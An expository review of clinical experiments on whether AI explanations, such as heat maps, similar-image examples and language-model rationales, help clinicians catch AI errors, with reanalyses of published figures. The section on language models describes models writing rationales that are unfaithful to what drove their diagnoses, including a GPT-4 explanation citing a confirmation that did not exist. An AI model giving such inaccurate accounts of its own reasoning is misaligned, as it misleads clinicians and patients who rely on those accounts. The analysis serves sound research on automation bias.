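Some of the best-known positive results come from experiments in which the advice was never wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays, which came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays had arrows pointing at the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI and told the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

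The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). These gains are too similar to show that non-specialists benefit more, although the paper's title emphasises that group. The analysis covers only six of the eight cases because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

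Participants in this experiment said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, which was always right, so their accuracy was how often they agreed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the arrows helped doctors see what is on the X-ray or just made the suggestion more persuasive. If the arrows helped doctors see, they should also help them reject a bad suggestion, but if they only made the suggestion more persuasive, the same 5.7-point gain would become a loss whenever the suggestion is wrong.

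Gaube and colleagues wanted to test an ideal scenario, and they feared that a few errors among eight cases would make participants dismiss the adviser. They suspect that participants would have failed to reject wrong advice, because doctors in an earlier experiment with the same cases often failed to do so. A senior radiologist had also placed the arrows, so they did not explain an AI's output. They seemed to help at least as much when participants believed that the advice came from a human. The regression implies an odds ratio for the arrows of 2.3 with the human label and about 1.3 with the AI label, although the difference may be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pointing at a lesion helps clinicians than that explaining a model does.

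*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation because it used only correct advice. It acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

### Where a gain in accuracy comes from

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive result in dermatology with a working model that made real mistakes. The researchers trained the classifier on explanations written by dermatologists, and it got 86.5% right on its internal test set. They asked 76 dermatologists to classify 16 close-up images each, half melanomas and half ordinary moles. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw the AI's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same images again, with the diagnosis and an explanation that named a feature dermatologists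 use and marked its location.

Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of just under half an image per dermatologist. The group's earlier trial, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain from explanations. Chanda and colleagues suggest the results differed because the earlier trial used a less accurate classifier, gave participants extra questions to answer, and displayed every explanation the software generated, including low-confidence ones. The new version displayed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

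All the dermatologists saw the explanations second, so practice could explain some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But the studies they cite used radiology images, and a dermatologist can do better on a second look without remembering the first.

The paper's main results do not give accuracy separately for AI-right and AI-wrong cases, but for part of the trial its figures allow an estimate. With only two possible diagnoses, a dermatologist is correct either by agreeing with a right prediction or by disagreeing with a wrong one. Let $x$ be the change in the number of correct decisions on AI-right cases and $y$ the change on AI-wrong cases. Then

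$$\Delta\,\text{correct} = x + y, \qquad \Delta\,\text{agreements} = x - y$$

because each extra correct decision on an AI-wrong case is one agreement fewer. The trial included 25 dermatologists whose gaze the researchers followed with a dedicated eye tracker, and who made 400 decisions in each phase. Their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which is about 9 more correct decisions. The number of decisions that agreed with the AI rose from 342 to 355, or by 13. Solving the two equations gives $x = 11$ and $y = -2$.

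In this group, the whole gain came from cases in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in about 54 of the 400 decisions, as its test accuracy suggests, the dermatologists overruled 24 of those errors without explanations and 22 with them. This estimate assumes that the AI made the same predictions in both phases. A difference of two decisions could easily be due to chance, and even the group's overall gain was not statistically significant. But there is no sign in these figures that the explanations helped dermatologists catch errors.

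The eye trackers recorded how often a dermatologist's gaze paused on a spot. Dermatologists paused more often when they disagreed with the AI, both with explanations (an average of 22.7 pauses, compared with 16.7 when they agreed) and without them (19.6 compared with 14.2). In the cases that the AI got wrong, there was no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

### Example cases, and a measure of appropriate reliance

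Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a prototype network that estimates gestational age, the number of weeks a pregnancy has lasted, from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. The network matches parts of the image with parts of earlier images, so its explanation amounts to "this looks like a 30-week fetus". Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

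Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 images, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and the explanation. At least a day passed between stages. Their mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations as well. This further improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues analysed the stages as if different people had completed them. A paired test is more suitable because the same ten people completed every stage. Applied to the published changes, it gives a p-value of about 0.35, which is still not significant. The 95% interval for the effect of adding explanations runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7.

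Six participants improved with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One participant who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another lost interest in the model's predictions, stopped looking at them and did 4.4 days worse. A third complained that the matched regions sometimes came from a different part of the skull than the one in the image. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before.

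No factor known beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Participants who later rated them helpful tended to be those whose error had fallen (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). Average confidence rose slightly with the explanations, although accuracy did not clearly improve.

An estimate in days is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues needed another way to define a case in which the participant should follow the AI. They compared the AI with the participant's own unaided estimate. Let $y$ be the true age, $\hat{y}_1$ the participant's first estimate, $\hat{y}_2$ the estimate after seeing the AI's advice, and $\hat{y}_m$ the AI's estimate. Two yes-or-no values follow:

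$$R = 1 \ \text{if}\ |\hat{y}_2 - \hat{y}_m| < |\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_m|, \qquad E = 1 \ \text{if}\ |\hat{y}_m - y| < |\hat{y}_1 - y|$$

and both are 0 otherwise. $R$ records whether the participant moved towards the AI, and $E$ whether the AI was closer to the truth than the participant had been. Reliance is appropriate when $R = E$. Moving towards a worse AI is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance. The invented cases below all have a true age of 200 days.

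| First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 206 | 190 | Appropriate reliance |
| 180 | 206 | 180 | Under-reliance |
| 197 | 212 | 205 | Over-reliance |
| 190 | 212 | 201 | Over-reliance |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure. The AI was off by 12 days and the participant by only 10, so moving towards the AI counts as over-reliance. But the two errors were in opposite directions, and the final estimate was off by only one day. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. The measure also treats a one-day move towards the AI's answer the same as full acceptance.

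Appropriate reliance was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant difference. A hospital interested in errors also needs to know how often participants followed the AI when it was worse than they were. Suppose the AI is worse than the participant on 20 of 100 images, and the participant moves towards its answer on 12 of those. Over-reliance is then 12% of all images, but 60% of the images where the AI was worse.

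Participants also had little reason to resist the AI. The model's mean error was 9.4 days on its own, so most participants would have done better to copy it every time. In the final stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Explanations could therefore have reduced the average error mainly by persuading participants to accept good advice, rather than by helping them reject bad advice.

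### When the display adds more and more detail

Designers can also add information in steps. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images in each of five conditions:

1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis
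3. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
4. the same with the suspected tumour marked on the image
5. the same with areas of high and low confidence inside the marking

High confidence scores raised the clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the system too much, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree. Some of the added features increased stress. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, probably this one, in which more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and had no effect on trust.

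The main result is about confidence scores rather than explanations. Conclusions about the tumour markings are harder to draw because every clinician went through the conditions in the same order, so they saw the most detailed display when they had the most practice and were perhaps the most tired. The AI was 81% accurate, so each clinician saw about two wrong predictions in each condition.

The way Rezaeian and colleagues collected the answers may also have encouraged agreement. Clinicians rated their agreement with the AI from 1 to 5 and had to enter their own diagnosis only if their rating was below 3. An unsure clinician could therefore choose 3 without giving an alternative diagnosis.

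### A check outside imaging

If explanations failed only because pixels have no meaning of their own, they should work better with clinical measurements. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 86 intensive care doctors. The doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They saw some patients' data alone. For other patients, they also saw the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

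Adding explanations to the AI's suggestions had almost no influence on the doses doctors prescribed. Without explanations, the suggestions shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with the doses doctors chose from the data alone. With explanations, the shift was 85 ml per hour. For the other drug, the shift was the same with and without explanations.

The explanations were also weak. The AI sorts each patient into one of 750 groups of similar patients and suggests the doses that go with the group. The explanation listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the group's average. A measurement can be typical of a group without being relevant to the dose, and several doctors said the listed items made little physiological sense. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 1.97, and the other doctors rated it at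 2.22.

Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so developers can't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether explanations change decisions. This result is consistent with the ultrasound study, where the ratings correlated with improved accuracy, because a doctor can find an explanation useful for deciding to ignore the advice.

Nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis, so the experiment could not separate right from wrong advice. Two older studies that Nagendran and colleagues cite did include wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with incorrect AI advice about a skin problem. In the other, which tested software that recommends antidepressants, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. According to Nicolson and colleagues, explanations of wrong predictions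 in that study made treatment decisions worse.

### Why the results are mixed

Results are similarly mixed across clinical AI as a whole. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed the performance of clinicians working with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two.

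The simplest possible reason is that the studies contained too few AI errors. Gaube and colleagues' participants made no decisions on wrong AI advice. The accuracy of the AI systems suggests that Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists made about 160 such decisions with explanations, and Rezaeian and colleagues' clinicians made about 50 in each condition. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the group with heat maps assessed at most 678 patients for whom the AI gave biased advice.

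Even that may not be enough, because several things must happen before an explanation corrects an error. Suppose a heat map looks odd in half of the cases that the AI gets wrong. Clinicians who were about to follow the AI notice this 60% of the time, change their minds in 70% of the cases where they notice, and then choose the right diagnosis 80% of the time. The map would correct about 17% of the errors they would otherwise have followed. If clinicians already decide correctly on 60% of AI-wrong cases, the map raises this to only about 67%. By the formula above, a study needs about 800 decisions on AI-wrong cases in each condition to detect such an effect. Having too few AI errors can therefore explain why so many results are not significant, but it is not evidence of a benefit.

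Weak explanations may be another reason clinicians miss wrong answers. The sepsis explanations barely related to the dose, and some of the matched ultrasound regions confused their users. A method may also expose only some kinds of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread, interviews suggested that one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but not how the software derived a stage from them. The scoping review does mention two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as good explanations should. But better methods would not solve the whole problem, because the heat maps of Jabbour and colleagues' biased model showed its defect plainly and clinicians still followed the model's advice.

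Explanations do affect some clinicians differently from others, but the differences are easy to overstate. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, 34 dermatologists improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. With only 16 images, a dermatologist who changes two or three answers at random can easily finish one image up or down, so these counts would look similar even if explanations had the same small effect on everybody. The ultrasound study offers better evidence, because a participant who goes from agreeing with the model on about 32 of 65 images to agreeing on 64 has not done so by chance. If explanations lead some clinicians to accept advice and others to dismiss it, large effects in opposite directions can average out to almost zero. Hospitals can't yet make use of these differences, since Nicolson and colleagues found no way to tell in advance who would benefit.

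The remaining possibility is that heat maps and example cases do little or nothing to help clinicians catch errors. This is more plausible because the neurosurgeons and the sonographers both saw the explanations last, when practice should have helped them, and still gained little. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a trial in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating real patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

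The evidence on the kinds of heat map tested so far fits little or no effect better than a large benefit. Example cases have been tested much less with wrong advice, so there is less reason to rule them out. But in the prototype study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.

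## Do written explanations from language models help clinicians catch errors?

A clinician has to work out what a warm patch on a heat map means, whereas a written explanation such as "the border is irregular" names a finding the clinician can look for. Concept bottleneck models also name findings, but they usually need training images in which experts have labelled those findings. A language model can write a paragraph about any image without such labels, but the paragraph may be unrelated to the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

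### How a language model writes a rationale

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. For an image $x$, an instruction $q$ and a text of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole text is

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x,q) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid x,\,q,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

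Developers train the network on human writing and then on feedback about its answers. Both kinds of training make it more likely to write what a doctor might write about such an image. Neither normally includes a check that the explanation describes what happened inside the network, so fluent wording is not evidence that it does.

In some systems, the language model explains a diagnosis that a different model made. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an image classifier to diagnose photographs of skin, then sent each photograph and the classifier's label to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. In the prompt, they told GPT-4V that the image "is diagnosed as" the label and asked for the reasons. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and write nothing else, which left no room to flag a label that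 looked wrong.

GPT-4V never received the classifier's weights or gradients, so its text could match what the classifier used only by coincidence. If the classifier had responded to a surgical pen mark, GPT-4V would probably still have described the lesion's border.

Other systems use a single language model for both the diagnosis and the explanation. The order of the text then matters, because later tokens can't change earlier ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to diagnose a 59-year-old woman with a painful, long-blind right eye, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver, and explain the diagnosis step by step. GPT-4 gave the diagnosis first, metastatic melanoma of the eye, and then listed the supporting findings. The diagnosis was right, and the network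 may well have used those findings to reach it, but the written steps came after the diagnosis, so they can't have led to it.

One step in the model's explanation, headed "Pathological Confirmation", cited the removal of the eye. The case description gave only the reasons for the removal, which were to relieve the patient and to obtain tissue. It included no laboratory result, so nothing had been confirmed. A radiologist could catch this mistake by rereading the description.

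If the model writes its reasoning before the diagnosis, the reasoning becomes part of the input and can influence the diagnosis. But the model can also use the image and the instruction directly, so the diagnosis may depend on something the reasoning leaves out. LLaVA-RAD, the chest X-ray model that gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, could still write a convincing sentence about a shadow in the right lung.

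Researchers can test whether a model's written explanations include what influenced its diagnoses by adding a cue to the instruction. Suppose they add "a colleague suspects melanoma" to the instruction for 200 photographs, and the diagnosis changes for 40 of them. If the explanation mentions the colleague in 10 of those 40 cases, the other 30 explanations leave out the cue that changed the diagnosis. Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning and check whether the diagnosis changes.

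Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate whether each explanation fitted the image, and Spitzer and colleagues recorded whether each explanation was medically correct. These checks measure whether an explanation is plausible, but neither study tested whether it was faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models' explanations to be unfaithful, and they accept that such explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

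An unfaithful explanation could still help a clinician catch an error if it contains claims the clinician can check against the patient. Experiments can test whether this happens in practice.

### Lay people and four kinds of explanation

Xu and colleagues recruited 623 people without medical training and showed each of them 12 photographs of melanomas and ordinary moles. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw the AI's prediction and confidence in one of four forms: alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with three similar images, or with text from GPT-4V. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main results for text as the preprint, which is the source of the more detailed breakdowns here.

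The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points. The last column combines the first two columns using the team accuracy formula, with the AI right in 10 of 12 cases.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
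| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

An explanation that helped people judge the AI's advice would increase the gain when the AI is right and reduce the loss when it is wrong. In this experiment, the displays with larger gains also had larger losses, as one would expect if the explanations simply made people follow the AI more.

The software retrieved similar images only from those with the predicted label, so a participant who received a wrong prediction of melanoma saw three melanomas next to the harmless mole. If the software had ignored the label, it might have retrieved a mixture of moles and melanomas, which would have warned the participant that the prediction could be wrong.

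The evidence that text explanations made people depend more on the AI is fairly good. The gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was 11.3 points wider with text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.032). Text increased the gain when the AI was right by 4.8 points and the loss when it was wrong by 6.5 points, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11), so their exact sizes are uncertain. Results with heat maps differed from those with the prediction alone by less than one point in either direction.

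Participants did not seem to weigh the content of the text. When the AI was right but the dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, text still raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. When the AI was wrong, text weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues report that, in its wrong explanations, GPT-4V rarely described signs that were absent but often cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to see. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. Many harmless moles are slightly asymmetrical, so a lay person who looks for asymmetry after reading this will probably find some.

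The average benefit also had limited value because AI advice did not clearly help participants recognise cancer. Across all four displays, it raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points, but the 0.5-point gain on melanomas was not significant.

### At what accuracy does text become harmful?

With the AI right in 10 of 12 cases, text beat the prediction alone by about 3 points. Its advantage depends on the AI's accuracy $p$:

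$$\Delta A = 4.8\,p - 6.5\,(1-p)$$

This is zero when $p$ is $6.5/11.3$, or about 58%. Below that level, text does worse than the prediction alone, if its effects stay the same both on cases the AI gets right and on cases it gets wrong.

By then, however, participants would do better without any AI. The prediction alone lowers their accuracy when the AI is right less than 63% of the time, and the prediction with text does so when the AI is right less than 61% of the time. At 58%, both reduce accuracy by a little over one point. On these figures, adding text gives higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI is accurate enough to help.

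However, the average gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. Among 1,000 lesions, with an AI as accurate as the study's, text explanations would lead to about 40 more correct decisions when the AI was right and 11 more wrong decisions when it was wrong, compared with the prediction alone. The published breakdown doesn't show how many of the 11 would be missed melanomas.

### Primary care physicians

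In a harder task, Xu and colleagues had 153 primary care physicians look at photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and type up to three diagnoses, with no options to choose from. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a skin lymphoma. On average, the AI was right in about 9.5 of each physician's 12 cases.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, heat maps by 21.6, similar images by 21.0 and text by 17.7. Text ranked last for physicians, although it ranked first for lay people. The 8.1-point difference between text and the prediction alone for physicians was not significant.

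None of the four displays significantly changed the physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to AI errors, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "were not tripped up" by them.

The data do not support a conclusion this strong, because the physicians were rarely right without help when the AI was wrong. If they were right about 11.5% of these cases on their own, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Lay people lost almost twice that with text explanations. Accuracy also misses some cases in which a physician followed the AI. A physician who first typed "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and then switched to the AI's wrong answer, "atopic dermatitis", was wrong both times, so the accuracy figures did not change. To measure resistance to wrong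 advice on a task this hard, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more deference among them. Participants counted as deferential if they diagnosed some cases correctly when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. This measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing two cases that the AI got wrong, and would usually count as deferential. The definition also partly explains why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, since people who can correctly diagnose a case that the AI got wrong tend to know more.

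Written explanations may have given physicians a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 among physicians who received them, compared with 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, the other displays weakened this correlation, but written explanations did not. A physician who doubts a wrong diagnosis can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist, so this could prevent harm even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate. But only about 40 of the 153 physicians received written explanations, so the finding needs repeating.

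### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's output. The others saw the output first, then reconsidered their answer after the software hid the output. Final accuracy was about the same in the two groups, both among lay people and among physicians.

The order seemed to have more effect on deference. The share of lay people counted as deferential was on average 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, but this difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received text. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu calling this "particularly strong deference".

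Xu and colleagues assigned the order at random, so the groups were likely to have similar knowledge, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between physicians and students. But they divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to roughly four physicians. The result justifies further study of presentation order, but it isn't a reliable estimate of its effect.

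### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues report a more encouraging result. In late 2025, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed their diagnoses freely. A control group worked without AI, and the other three groups received one of these outputs from GPT-4:

- a short answer with the most likely diagnosis
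- a differential diagnosis, which lists five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with a brief comment on each
- a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation

Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group that received lists. The short answers and the lists did not significantly improve accuracy.

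Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors. Part of the gain may simply be because the step-by-step advice was more accurate. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the short answers. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one more correct answer in 20 could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain in their accuracy. It would account for less if some radiologists would have caught the error in the short answer anyway.

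Several analyses that tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the accuracy of the advice gave conflicting results. Step-by-step explanations still did better than short answers in a regression that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct (P = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The published percentages imply only eight such cases. Accuracy on them was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with short answers and 95.8% with lists.

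Another analysis adjusts for the radiologists' experience and computer skills. According to the article, step-by-step explanations then had a 7.0-point advantage over short answers, which was not significant (P = 0.081). However, the article gives the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so at least one of the two is probably a mistake. If 7.0 points is actually the advantage of short answers over no AI, the adjusted advantage of step-by-step explanations over short answers would be 8.1 points. This analysis therefore can't establish whether step-by-step explanations work better than short answers.

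The short answers also sometimes gave brief reasons, so the experiment in effect compared more text with less text. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, and the short answers averaged 63.

### Did the radiologists catch more errors?

The most direct test of Spitzer and colleagues' interpretation is how often radiologists rejected wrong advice. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

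| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed correct advice | Radiologists rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 20–37% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 70% |

Radiologists rejected wrong advice no more often with step-by-step explanations than with short answers. They did better with explanations than with lists of five possible diagnoses, but mostly because they did so badly with the lists. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis listed was wrong, the second was correct, yet radiologists still usually gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so physicians stop looking for alternatives, but that can't explain why they passed over a correct diagnosis already on the list.

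There is little sign that radiologists checked the reasoning. When a correct diagnosis came with a step-by-step explanation, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time if it was right. If they had checked the steps, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was wrong. They may have judged the diagnosis by looking at the scan and paid little attention to the steps.

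Radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis may also have to supply the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group's average accuracy must have been below 80%. Given how often its members followed correct advice, they could have been right in at most about 37% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They rejected the AI's answer in 70% of those cases, so nearly half or more of their rejections led to a different wrong diagnosis.

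These rates come from few cases. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong about four patients, and its short answers about five. The two formats also did not produce the same errors, so the rejection rates may partly reflect how obvious each error was on the scan. A better experiment would show radiologists the same wrong diagnosis with and without the steps.

### Why the results differ between groups

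Neither of the two studies found that people caught more of the AI's errors with a longer explanation than with the prediction alone or a short answer. Lay people seemed to catch fewer, radiologists caught about as many, and the physicians' task was too difficult to show whether longer explanations made a difference. The studies seem to disagree about whether text helps mainly because their results differed when the AI was right.

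The tasks account for some of the difference on cases where the AI was right. A physician who can't identify a rash benefits greatly from the name "pityriasis rosea", which is often enough to bring the condition to mind, and a paragraph of reasons adds little. A lay person choosing between two options has already considered both, so reasons can determine which one they choose.

Expertise probably matters too. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, argues that an expert can compare an explanation with existing knowledge, but for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". His argument fits the lay results and is plausible for radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. The experiments don't prove it, because Xu and colleagues gave lay people and physicians different tasks, and Spitzer and colleagues tested only radiologists.

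The participants also differed in what they could check. The radiologists had a description of the patient as well as scans, so they could check whether the patient had been blind for years or whether the liver contained masses. The lay participants had only one photograph and a sentence about an uneven border, and unevenness is a matter of degree. Even radiologists often disagree about the edge of a breast mass. Text may be safer when it refers to facts that readers can check for themselves. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same wrong diagnosis with either checkable facts or vague visual descriptions.

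Finally, Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to defend the classifier's label, while GPT-4 in the radiology study produced its own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction may have encouraged a confident tone. Asking for evidence against the label as well might have produced less misleading text.

### How much do newer models change?

Both studies used GPT-4 models from early 2024, although Spitzer and colleagues tested their radiologists in late 2025. Their figures for the model's accuracy and the rate of mistakes in its explanations are therefore out of date. A hospital shouldn't assume that a current model would be wrong in about a fifth of such cases, or that its list of possible diagnoses would be equally poor.

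Text explanations would look better on average if the AI were more accurate. With the lay participants' figures and an AI that is right 95% of the time, text explanations would beat the prediction alone by 4.2 points instead of 3.

Findings about the participants' behaviour don't become outdated in the same way, because people still have to judge a fluent argument for a wrong answer. A model that writes better may make that argument more convincing. The errors that remain in better models also tend to be the harder ones, which clinicians may be less able to spot. But a newer model's explanations might convey uncertainty more accurately or include a warning that the image doesn't support a diagnosis.

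A newer language model also doesn't solve the problem in Xu and colleagues' set-up, because it would still receive only a photograph and the classifier's label, which don't show what the classifier used to reach that label. Developers would have to give the language model some evidence from the classifier, such as the measured effect of covering each region of the photograph, and then check that the text reports this evidence correctly.

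## What else helps clinicians catch AI errors?

Heat maps and written explanations take up screen space and some of the clinician's attention, which a hospital could use differently. The software could show how reliable each prediction is, or withhold doubtful ones. The hospital could also have clinicians judge the image before they see the AI's answer, or teach them where the tool tends to fail.

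### Showing how uncertain the AI is

A predicted risk helps a clinician only if it matches how often patients given that risk have the disease. A model is well calibrated if about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease, and the same holds for every other level of risk. The table below uses invented data and groups 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals by the pneumonia risk a model gave them.

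| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Had pneumonia at hospital A | Had pneumonia at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 (5%) | 60 (10%) |
| 40% | 300 | 120 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated at hospital A. At hospital B, its lowest risks are too low and its highest too high. Developers often summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error, which averages them and weights each group by its size:

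$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|p_b - o_b| = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.09$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of patients in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of patients, $p_b$ is the predicted risk and $o_b$ is the observed risk. The average gap is 9 points, but it is 30 points among the patients whose diagnosis looks most certain, and a clinician is least likely to double-check those diagnoses.

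Good calibration isn't enough either. At hospital A, 240 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, so a model that gave everyone a 24% risk would be perfectly calibrated there but wouldn't help clinicians tell which patients have it.

A single probability also doesn't show whether another equally good model would give a similar one. To find out, developers can train several networks separately and compare their predictions, a method called a deep ensemble. Suppose five networks give one patient probabilities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.83, and another patient 0.98, 0.55, 0.95, 0.67 and 0.95. Both patients average 0.82, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for the first and 0.18 for the second, so the radiologist has more reason to doubt the second prediction. Monte Carlo dropout, which Sáez's imagined dispatch tool used, instead produces a range of predictions by running a single network repeatedly.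 According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, both methods mainly measure uncertainty that comes from the model's limited knowledge. Estimating the uncertainty that comes from a noisy or ambiguous image typically requires a model designed to do so.

All of these figures can mislead after a distribution shift. The formula that turns a network's score into a probability doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training images. A score of 4 becomes 98% whether it comes from a typical pneumonia or from an unfamiliar implant that activates the same filters. An ensemble may not help, because five networks that learned the same hospital marker from the same X-rays will give the same wrong answer.

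In *PolypSAM-Open*, a model meant to outline polyps in colonoscopy images drew neat, coherent outlines on surgical instruments. A measure of how unfamiliar each image was to the model rated an instrument as more unfamiliar than a real polyp only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The paper proposes a separate score, based on an image's distance from the training data, that would trigger a warning for such images.

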